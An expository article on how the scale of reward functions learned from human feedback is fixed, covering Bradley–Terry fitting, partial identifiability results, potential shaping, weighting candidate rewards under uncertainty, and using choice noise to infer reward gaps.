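# Comparing the magnitudes of reward functions learned from human feedback

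## Why the size of a learned reward matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, rather than on a measure of success that a programmer writes in advance. People compare pairs of outputs, a fitting procedure turns their choices into a numerical score, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers have used RLHF on most well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

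A learned reward function gives each output a numerical score, but the people who gave the feedback usually said only which of two outputs they liked better, and more than one reward function will fit their answers. An AI system that has to act before anyone knows which function is right can try to weigh them against each other. To do that, someone has to decide whether 5 points under one function are worth as much as 5 points under another. Economists faced this problem before machine learning, when they tried to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and philosophers later faced it when they asked how to act without knowing which moral theory is true.

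### From choices to a reward function

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome, step or response, with higher numbers meaning better. A policy is a rule for acting: for each situation it gives the probability of each available action. For a chatbot the situation is the user's prompt, the action is a response, and the policy is the language model itself. The aim of reinforcement learning, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it, is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

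$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

Here $R(s_h,a_h)$ is the reward for taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The expectation is an average over all possible random outcomes. For a chatbot that earns one reward per response, the sum has a single term, so the quantity is the expected reward. Averaging uses the sizes of the rewards, so a one-in-five chance of 10 points counts as much as 2 points for certain.

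In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function $R$. RLHF instead fits a reward function to people's answers to queries, typically "which of these two is better?". It then trains the policy against the fitted function, which produces new behaviour to ask about. The two phases can repeat, but many systems run them only once.

Fitting requires some assumption about how a person's choices depend on the rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that a person picks A over B is

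$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. When the rewards of two responses differ by 1 point, the person picks the better one 50% of the time with $\beta=0$, about 73% with $\beta=1$, and about 95% with $\beta=3$. This rate approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the usual version of the model omits $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone.

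Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how engineers do this for language models. They take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and give it a prompt with two responses, one that an annotator chose and one that they rejected. The training loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula above with $\beta=1$. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The result is a reward model, a network that can score any response, including ones that no person has seen. Policy training then maximises the expected score, usually minus a penalty for drifting from the original language model, weighted by the KL coefficient $\lambda$.

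The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the loss. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the predicted probabilities unless $\beta$ is divided by 100. The scale of a learned reward is hard to determine because $\beta$ can offset a change in scale in this way.

### What a ranking leaves out

Ordinal information covers which option is better, but not by how much. Cardinal information also covers how large one difference in value is compared with another. Ordinal information is enough for choosing between options with certain outcomes, but not between options whose outcomes depend on chance.

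The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who ranks three holidays, with Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, such as 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, or 0, 0.25 and 1. If the person must choose between Bangkok for certain and a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam, the coin flip has an expected value of 0.5 on both sets of numbers. Bangkok is therefore the better choice on the first set and the coin flip is better on the second, even though both sets represent the same ranking.

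Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to find the missing information. Their method replaces the fair coin with a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff that has adjustable odds, and finds the chance of Cardiff at which the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, and the first set of numbers was the right one.

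Some freedom remains, because the 0 and the 1 at the ends were arbitrary. Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4, Cardiff 5 serves equally well: it comes from multiplying the old numbers by 4 and adding 1. Multiplying every value by one positive number and adding a constant is a positive affine transformation, and it leaves all choices between gambles unchanged. The coin flip is now worth 3 against Bangkok's 4, so Bangkok still wins. The general reason fits on a line. For any utility function $u$ and any $a>0$,

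$$\mathbb{E}[a\,u+b]=a\,\mathbb{E}[u]+b$$

so whichever gamble had the higher expectation before still has it afterwards. A reward function known up to such a transformation settles every choice under risk, provided the person really does judge gambles by their expected value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms can be represented that way. Lambert doubts that the people who supply feedback obey them: their preferences drift as they work, and the visual layout of the options can sway them. Annotators also compare finished responses and not lotteries over responses, so the standard data do not contain the very comparisons that the theory relies on.

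The missing information matters even where nobody mentions gambling, because a change that improves a chatbot on some prompts can make it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models compared on three prompts. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The second has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first has the larger total improvement, 100 units to 0.4.

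### Multiplying one candidate by ten

In practice, several reward functions will fit the same preference data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models independently on the same data with identical settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to the same short answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, because Bradley–Terry training does not fix the constant added to all of a model's scores. But the models shared their data and settings, so the experiment probably understates how much two reasonable candidates can differ. A developer cannot simply keep the candidate that best predicts people's choices. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports in its review of the field that high accuracy on preference data does not guarantee good behaviour from the system trained on the resulting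 reward.

When it is unclear which reward function is right, the natural response is to keep several candidates, give each a credence (the probability that it is the right one), and choose the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, formalize this for an agent that is unsure which moral theory to follow. If theory $i$ has credence $C_i$ and assigns value $W_i$ to an action, the agent's reward is $\sum_i C_i W_i$. The same arithmetic applies when the candidates are reward functions learned from feedback instead of moral theories such as utilitarianism.

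Suppose an assistant can give a blunt answer, A, or a tactful one, B, and has never received human feedback comparing the two. It assigns probability 0.6 to the reward function $R_1$, under which the person values bluntness, and 0.4 to $R_2$, under which they value tact.

| Option | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $0.6\,R_1+0.4\,R_2$ | Same sum with $R_2$ multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
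| B (tactful) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |

With the numbers as first written, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Multiplying $R_2$ by anything above 1.5 makes B win, and a factor of 10 makes it win by 4 to 0.6. Yet $R_2$ and $10R_2$ rank all options and gambles the same way. By the standard of the previous section they are the same reward function in different units, but the assistant's behaviour depends on which one a programmer happened to write down.

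Adding a constant to $R_2$, by contrast, does not change the decision. If $R_2$ gives A 7 and B 8, the sums are 3.4 and 3.2, and A still wins by 0.2, because the constant raises both options equally. Only the multiplier can change the decision, because it weights $R_2$ in the sum just as a probability does. Multiplying $R_2$ by 10 has the same effect on the decision as raising the credence in it from 0.4 to about 0.87, even though a change of units is not evidence for $R_2$.

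Ecoffet and Lehman make the same point with two theories, one measured in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils". The second gets far too much weight merely because its numbers are a million times larger. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, which is about how to weigh the welfare of humans against that of other animals, Michael St. Jules similarly finds that expected values can differ radically depending on which unit one holds fixed across the possibilities.

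Engineers face a milder version of this problem when they compare training runs. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) covers five kinds of reward, from a bare right-or-wrong signal to a separate model that scores each step of the reasoning, and treats their raw values as incomparable. It rescales each reward so that the lowest value within a given reward system and compute budget becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This preserves the order of results within each system, but it doesn't make a 0.8 under one reward as good as a 0.8 under another, because the endpoints depend on which runs were included. The paper sensibly also reports a common accuracy measure where it has one.

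### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "the scale of the reward" tend to run three problems together.

One kind of comparison is between differences within a single reward function, such as whether a person cares more about the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok than about the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. We can learn this from the person's choices between lotteries, at least if their preferences obey the axioms of expected utility. The result doesn't depend on the choice of units, because the unit cancels out of any ratio between two differences.

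The assistant with $R_1$ and $R_2$ needed to compare magnitudes *across hypotheses about one person*. Asking the person to choose between A and B would show which answer they prefer in that case, but not how to weigh the remaining candidates against each other in the next case that nobody has asked about. Even knowing exactly which gambles each candidate favours would not determine the multiplier between them.

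The remaining comparison is between people. Two travellers may rank all holidays, and all lotteries over them, in the same order with Cardiff at the top, yet one would be delighted to go there while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that preferences alone do not justify comparisons between people. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this problem formally analogous to comparing moral theories. The algebra supports this, since each function in both problems has its own arbitrary unit.

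The analogy has limits, though. Fairness is a reason to count both people's interests because both people exist. But at most one of two incompatible hypotheses about a person is true, and it is harder to see why fairness would require counting a false one. On the other hand, rival hypotheses about one person have more in common than two strangers do. They describe someone with the same bank balance and the same habitual mistakes, which might serve as a common scale.

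When a dataset combines several annotators' judgements in money, rescaling each annotator's figures separately determines how much one person's dollar counts against another's, which is a comparison across people. Whitfill and Slocum make this comparison when they divide the figures from each of their five annotators by that annotator's own standard deviation, although they say they are modelling a single preference, the developer's, and so do not need to aggregate across people. They justify the division on the ground that multiplying a reward function by a constant loses nothing, which is correct for a single annotator considered alone.

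### Where a common scale could come from

There are four main views about what could fix the multiplier between candidate reward functions. The first is that noise in people's choices already supplies the scale, since under the Bradley–Terry model with a single $\beta$, a more lopsided split in choices implies a larger difference in reward. Whitfill and Slocum reject this and hold that strength of preference must be measured directly, for example by asking people how much money an improvement is worth to them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat the scale as a convention to be chosen for its fairness, and they tentatively favour giving every candidate the same variance. Others hold that no common scale exists or is needed. Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* describes a choice between helping two elephants and helping one human in which the better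 option depends on the unit used, and one of Ecoffet and Lehman's proposals avoids a shared unit by giving each candidate an equal budget of votes to use on the decisions that matter most under that candidate.

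## What each kind of feedback can reveal

More data removes only some of the ambiguity in a learned reward. A million more rankings of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam would not show how much more a traveller likes one city than another. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what each common kind of feedback would leave undetermined even with unlimited data. Anything left undetermined has to be settled by an assumption.

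### Reward functions that produce the same data

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of feedback as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data a person with that reward function would produce. If the person's true reward function is $R^*$, a learner with unlimited data sees $f(R^*)$ and can at best find some $R'$ with $f(R')=f(R^*)$. The function $f$ therefore sorts all reward functions into groups whose members produce identical data. This sorting is called the invariance partition of $f$. A reward function is identifiable from $f$ if it is the only member of its group, and partially identifiable if the group has other members.

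Company does no harm if every member of the group gives the same answer in the intended use. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity of $f$ is harmless for $g$ when, for all pairs of reward functions,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

In the example of the assistant that was unsure whether its user values bluntness or tact, feedback that does not distinguish $R_2$ from $10R_2$ is harmless if the developer will maximise $R_2$ alone, since both have the same best policy, but harmful if the developer will maximise $0.6R_1+0.4R_2$, since the factor of 10 changed the winning answer. Most theorems in this field concern maximising a single reward function, so a reassuring result about ambiguity may not hold when the developer maximises a weighted sum.

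### Potential shaping

The theorems apply to environments with finitely many states. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and moves to a state $s'$, which may be chosen at random. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on all three. A trajectory is a whole run from a starting state, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards. A fragment is a finite stretch of a run that can begin anywhere.

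One change to the rewards comes up in almost every result. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with 0 for any state that ends the run, and replace $R$ by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping, which adds reward when the agent enters a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Suppose an agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state, with $\gamma=0.9$, and the middle state has a potential of 10 while the other two states have a potential of 0.

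| | Original $R$ | Shaped $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step from start to end | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Step from start to middle | 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Step from middle to end | 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Return of the direct route | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Return of the route through the middle | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 |

The first step of the detour now looks ten times as good and the second looks very bad, but the returns of both routes are unchanged. If the start also has a potential of 5, both returns fall by 5 and the detour's return is still 0.3 higher. In general, the potentials cancel along a trajectory and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. A large reward on a single step is therefore weak evidence that a person cares about that step, and differences between returns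 are a better guide to magnitude.

### Seven sources compared

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited feedback of each kind. "Noisy" means that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to returns. In every row, the rewards of steps that can never occur are also undetermined.

| Feedback | What it leaves open | Does the multiplier survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |
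| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action | Yes, given β |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing further | Yes, given β |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state | Yes, given β |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The multiplier; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and which of them are zero | No |
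| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the multiplier and the same restricted shaping | No |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | The multiplier and the same restricted shaping | No |

Inferring a reward function from behaviour, as in the first two rows, is called inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who always acts optimally shows which actions are best, but not by how much. Even this is true only if the person takes each optimal action some of the time. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good, would fit any behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that optimal behaviour also loses ordinal information. Except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always two reward functions that have the same optimal policies but rank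 the other policies differently.

A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often. They choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, minus the return from acting optimally throughout. Taking logarithms undoes the formula:

$$A(s,a)-A(s,b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}$$

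If a person takes one action nine times as often as another, the more frequent action has a higher return by about $2.2/\beta$. The frequencies give the sizes of differences in return, but not the rewards of individual steps, which potential shaping can still rearrange.

Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the most. The trick in the proof is to compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the person prefers the step to nothing with probability $p$, its reward is

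$$R(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$ and a preference of 88%, the reward is about 2. This fixes the zero point as well as the scale, but it requires people to answer a strange question. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of the result to the flexibility of these comparisons.

The set of whole trajectories does not include an empty one with a return of zero. The learner can choose one trajectory as a reference and find every other return relative to it, but comparisons cannot determine the reference's own return. The returns are therefore known only up to a single additive constant, like the 5 points that both routes lost in the example above. If people could instead report the exact return of every trajectory, the learner would gain only that constant.

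How much noiseless comparisons reveal about reward magnitudes depends on whether a run can add up several rewards. Suppose one state has two actions, worth 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice is worth exactly as much as taking the second once, so the person is indifferent between them. That tie fixes the second reward at $1+\gamma$ times the first and leaves only their common multiplier unknown. If each run earns one reward and stops, no such tie is available, and comparisons cannot distinguish rewards of 0, 1 and 5 from rewards of 0, 1 and 500. This is the case for a chatbot that earns one reward per response. For noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, the exact ambiguity is unknown, and Skalse and colleagues prove only a minimum.

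Choices between lotteries give returns up to a positive affine transformation, as they did for the three holidays, so the multiplier stays open.

Nearly every kind of feedback in the table is enough to find the best policy in the same environment. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which can fail where outcomes depend on chance. Only the three kinds that preserve the reward function's multiplier are enough for adding candidate reward functions together.

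### Why noisy answers reveal more than noiseless ones

An annotator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who makes none, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the reward gap. The choice frequencies also reveal the order of the options, since the better option wins more than half the time, but the order is not enough to work out the frequencies. Suppose a noisy annotator picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the gaps are about 1 and 3. A perfect annotator would pick A over B and B over C every time, which is consistent with any positive gaps.

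Noisy comparisons can supply the multiplier when lotteries cannot, because they measure each gap in reward against the annotator's own unreliability rather than against other gaps.

The inferred sizes of reward gaps therefore depend on the exact form of the noise. If an annotator hits the wrong key on one pair in ten, regardless of the reward gap, every pair splits 90–10 and only the order of the rewards can be recovered. Smaller mistakes about the form of the noise distort the inferred sizes. Under the Bradley–Terry curve, a 99.9% split implies a gap 6.9 times as large as a 73% split does. Under a curve based on the normal distribution, which is also commonly used, the ratio is only 5.0. The two curves are hard to tell apart for splits near 50–50 but diverge for lopsided splits, where the reward gaps are largest.

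The value of $\beta$ matters too. Skalse and Abate show that for Boltzmann-rational behaviour, a wrong $\beta$ is the only error in the model that never changes the inferred ranking of policies. It changes only the multiplier, so a developer who works with a single reward function may never notice the error.

The theorems assume that people judge the same pair enough times for the frequency to be known. If one annotator judges a pair once, the observed frequency is 0 or 1 and the formula returns an infinite gap. Reward models avoid this because one network fits many pairs at once, so judgments of similar pairs also affect its estimate for each pair. The scale of the learned rewards therefore depends partly on which pairs the network treats as similar, which the theorems do not cover.

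### One free constant for every prompt

For a chatbot, the starting state is the prompt $x$, and a trajectory is the prompt followed by a response $y$. The theorem on whole trajectories assumes that people compare any trajectory with any other, including ones with different starting states. The usual data for language models contain only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. For any function $b$ of the prompt, the reward function

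$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+b(x)$$

has the same differences within each prompt as $r$ and so predicts exactly the same choices. In terms of potential shaping, the potentials of the starting states no longer have to be equal.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) treats the simpler case of a single pool of items. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, but requiring the scores to sum to zero fixes that constant. For a chatbot trained on a million prompts, each prompt has its own pool of responses and its own constant to fix.

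Suppose two answers to a medical question score 2 and 5, and two poems written for another prompt score 7 and 8. Adding 10 to both medical scores makes them 12 and 15, which moves the medical answers from below both poems to above them. Annotators' choices between responses to the same prompt fit both sets of scores equally well, because the gaps are still 3 and 1. If $\beta$ is the same for both prompts, the improvement between the medical answers is three times as large as the improvement between the poems, whatever constant is added to each prompt's scores.

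Ordinary policy training needs only the score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant $b(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ changes every policy's expected score by the same amount, the average of $b(x)$, because the policy does not choose its prompts. The constants matter when someone compares scores from different prompts directly, for example to flag every answer below a threshold or to decide which of two tasks an assistant should work on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score is not a probability that the response is correct, and that uses such as safety gating need a separate calibration step.

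Scores from real reward models vary in how they relate to rank from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 responses to each of 10 random prompts, and plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. On most prompts the points fell well away from the line where score and rank would agree, and the distance varied by prompt. The same score can therefore belong to an outstanding answer on one prompt and a middling one on another. Free constants could produce some of this variation, but real differences between prompts in how good a typical response is could too, and the plot cannot separate the two.

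*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works around this problem when selecting training prompts on which the model did badly, which requires comparing scores across prompts. Scores had different distributions in different task domains, so the paper normalises them within each domain before selecting prompts. This makes scores more comparable across domains, but two prompts in the same domain can still have different constants added to their scores. If the normalisation also equalises the spread of scores, it changes the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt, which the comparisons had determined.

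A more direct remedy is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require both responses to share a prompt. It also shows that, when scores on each prompt follow a normal distribution, responses to different prompts differ more in score on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes the annotators' choices more reliable. Each such comparison constrains the difference between two prompts' constants, and enough comparisons to link all the prompts would leave only one undetermined constant overall. But it is unclear what the annotator should judge. Someone who prefers a passable diagnosis to an excellent limerick may do so because they consider medicine more important than limericks, and the constants would then reflect the importance of the topic as well as the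 quality of the answer.

Economists who infer payoffs from behaviour usually fix the reward of one action instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the standard version, which sets the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. A developer could do the same by giving a refusal a score of zero on every prompt. This would determine the constants, but only by assuming that refusing to write a poem is exactly as good as refusing to help build a bomb.

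### When the environment changes

Reward functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well in one environment can lead to serious errors in another. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the person values each state at 1. Behaviour depends only on the average, so rewards of 101 for A and −99 for B fit just as well. If the agent moves to an environment where the action leads to A 60% of the time, the action's true value is still 1, but its value under the alternative rewards is 21. If the action leads to A 40% of the time, that value is −19.

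Skalse and colleagues prove that this has no limit. For any choice of target values, some reward function fits the training behaviour perfectly and, in deployment, gives the target value to every action whose transition probabilities differ from those in training. The reward function has to satisfy two equations for each such action: the average reward under the old probabilities must equal the true one, and the average under the new probabilities must equal the target. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

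Skalse and Abate give a more natural example, in which an agent moves on a slippery grid. Choosing "right" takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. They construct two reward functions that both give an average reward of 1 for choosing right and −1 for choosing left. On a grid without slipping, one rewards the agent for going right and the other for going left.

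Changing the discount has a similar effect when rewards differ by potential shaping. In the earlier three-state example, with $\gamma$ raised from 0.9 to 0.95, the detour is worth 2.9 under the original rewards and beats the direct route's 2.5. Under the shaped rewards, the detour is worth only $10-0.95\times 8=2.4$, so the direct route wins. The shaping terms no longer cancel because they were matched to the old discount. A larger potential can make the mismatch arbitrarily large.

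Comparisons of trajectories avoid the first problem, because the annotator sees whether the agent landed in A or in B, but they don't avoid the second. They also don't determine the rewards of anything that could not happen in training. If such things become possible in deployment, their scores depend on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

These are worst-case results, and a learner biased towards simple reward functions would be unlikely to choose 101 and −99 over 1 and 1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions can make the inference valid. For instance, if reward depends only on the state and the action, no reward can be moved between A and B. This works only if the person's true reward function also satisfies the restriction, and behaviour in the training environment is not enough to confirm that it does.

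Data from a second environment can determine the rewards more precisely. If the person also shows a value of 1 for the action when A comes up 60% of the time, the two averages together imply that both rewards are 1. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a teaching method on this idea. The method first picks environments whose constraints complement each other, then picks informative questions within them that use little of the feedback budget. In environments held back for testing, agents taught this way lost much less return than agents whose teacher spread the same budget evenly.

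Their study also ranks kinds of feedback, and the ranking reverses as the number of queries grows. With five queries, demonstrations narrow the candidate rewards most, because each one implies that the person rejected many alternatives. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrow them most, because they can order all trajectories. The analysis treats every answer as noiseless, so each one becomes a condition of the form $w\cdot\Delta\ge 0$, where $w$ lists the reward's weights on features of the environment and $\Delta$ is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected trajectories. If $w$ meets such a condition, so does $10w$. More environments therefore narrow the direction of $w$ but not its length, so Larian and colleagues have to cap the length at 1 to give the set of candidates a finite volume.

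### Recent work on learning from behaviour

Ng and Russell noticed the ambiguity when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later described it for people who maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, a model that leads to much the same behaviour as Boltzmann rationality. Under this model one solution is always at hand: set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. If a person takes two actions 73% and 27% of the time, the rewards are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by 1 as they should. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes all the other solutions as this one plus a shaping term,

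$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

with one free number $\nu_t(s)$ for each state and time. It then chooses among them by assuming that the true reward has a simple structure, for example that most rewards are zero.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same limit to econometric work from 2002 and stresses that no estimator can overcome it, since two reward functions in the same group generate identical data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state rather than the reward of one action, which helps when people rarely take any single reference action. It also proves that the anchor often does not matter, because every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any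 two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount stay the same.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends these results from finite environments to continuous ones, such as one where a robot arm can take any position. It also addresses how much data the inference needs, whereas the earlier theorems assume unlimited data. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The error measure excludes differences in the weights that behaviour cannot reveal, so this fast rate applies only to the identifiable part of the reward.

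That guarantee holds even if the model of behaviour is wrong, but the weights then approach the best fit under the wrong model, which need not be what the person wants. In a doctoral thesis (2025) that shares its title with the paper by Skalse and Abate, Skalse argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. Even a small error can do severe damage when the stakes are low. If one person has reward function $\varepsilon R$ and another has the opposite, $-\varepsilon R$, both behave almost at random when $\varepsilon$ is small, so a tiny error in measuring their behaviour is enough to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate show that requiring all candidate reward functions to have the same overall size does not help, because adding the same large shaping term to both makes them equally big but leaves the two people's behaviour nearly identical and their preferences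 opposed.

None of these methods learns the unit of reward from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* assumes the scale of the choice noise is known and sets it to 1, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise fix the weight on unpredictability in advance. The reward functions they recover have definite magnitudes, measured in units of the assumed noise in the person's choices.

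## The view that noise in people's choices supplies the scale

People who judge which of two weights is heavier seldom make mistakes when one is twice the other, but often do when the two are nearly equal. The first of the four views holds that people also make more mistakes when two options are closer in reward, so their error rate measures the difference in reward between the options. On this view, developers don't need lotteries or prices to find the scale, because they can get it from the comparisons they already collect for RLHF.

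### From error rates to distances

Economists and psychologists justify this step with a random-utility model. Each option has a fixed reward, but at the moment of choice the person perceives it with a random disturbance $\varepsilon$ added, and picks whichever option then seems better. They pick A over B when

$$\beta\,r(A)+\varepsilon_A>\beta\,r(B)+\varepsilon_B$$

that is, when $\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))$. The probability of this depends on how the disturbances vary. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual assumption, which is that each one follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, complete the derivation: the difference between two independent Gumbel disturbances follows the logistic distribution,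 whose cumulative curve is the S-shape of the Bradley–Terry model. If $p$ is the probability of picking A, the odds $p/(1-p)$ therefore equal $\exp\big(\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$r(A)-r(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A standard Gumbel disturbance has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so with $\beta=1$, a gap of 1 point is about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise in how a person perceives one option. The table gives the formula's values for $\beta=1$. Its last column shows how many answers about a single pair are needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1.

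| How often people pick A | Gap in reward | Choices of B per 1,000 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 269 | 510 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 119 | 950 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1 | 100,000 |

Kaufmann and colleagues list other reasons for using this curve. It has a convenient formula, and it satisfies Duncan Luce's axiom that adding a third option does not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. It is also the distribution that assumes least about a person who, on average, gets within some fixed distance of the best available reward. Convenience is a poor reason to believe that real disturbances follow the curve, but the other two reasons at least connect it to an account of how people choose.

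The example of the assistant that was unsure whether its user values bluntness or tact shows the strength of this view. No choice between lotteries could separate $R_2$ from $10R_2$, but the two imply different rates of mistakes. Under $R_2$, the tactful answer scores 1 point higher, and a person with $\beta=1$ picks it 73% of the time. Under $10R_2$, it scores 10 points higher, and the same person picks it 99.995% of the time. A hundred choices that split 73 to 27 would rule out $10R_2$ for that person.

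The same reasoning puts rival candidates on a common scale. Two candidates that both predict a 73% split on some pair must both assign that pair a gap of $1/\beta$, even if they differ greatly on pairs that nobody has judged. The developer doesn't need to know $\beta$. If it is the same under every candidate, it only rescales the whole credence-weighted sum, which leaves the decision unchanged.

This approach works only if people make mistakes. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), a moderator tries to learn players' utilities from their responses to recommendations, but this becomes impossible as $\beta$ grows and the players approach perfect rationality.

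### Checking that the distances add up

This view can be tested because it places options on a line, so the distances between them must add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 point, so A should lead C by 2 points and beat it 88% of the time. Equivalently, the odds of about 2.7 to 1 for each of the first two pairs multiply to about 7.4 to 1 for A over C. The test doesn't require knowing $\beta$, because $\beta$ multiplies all three gaps equally.

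*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* first recovers the utility differences for each pair of actions, each pair up to its own unknown factor. It then relates these factors to each other by requiring the differences to be additive, but this requirement cannot determine a factor common to all of them.

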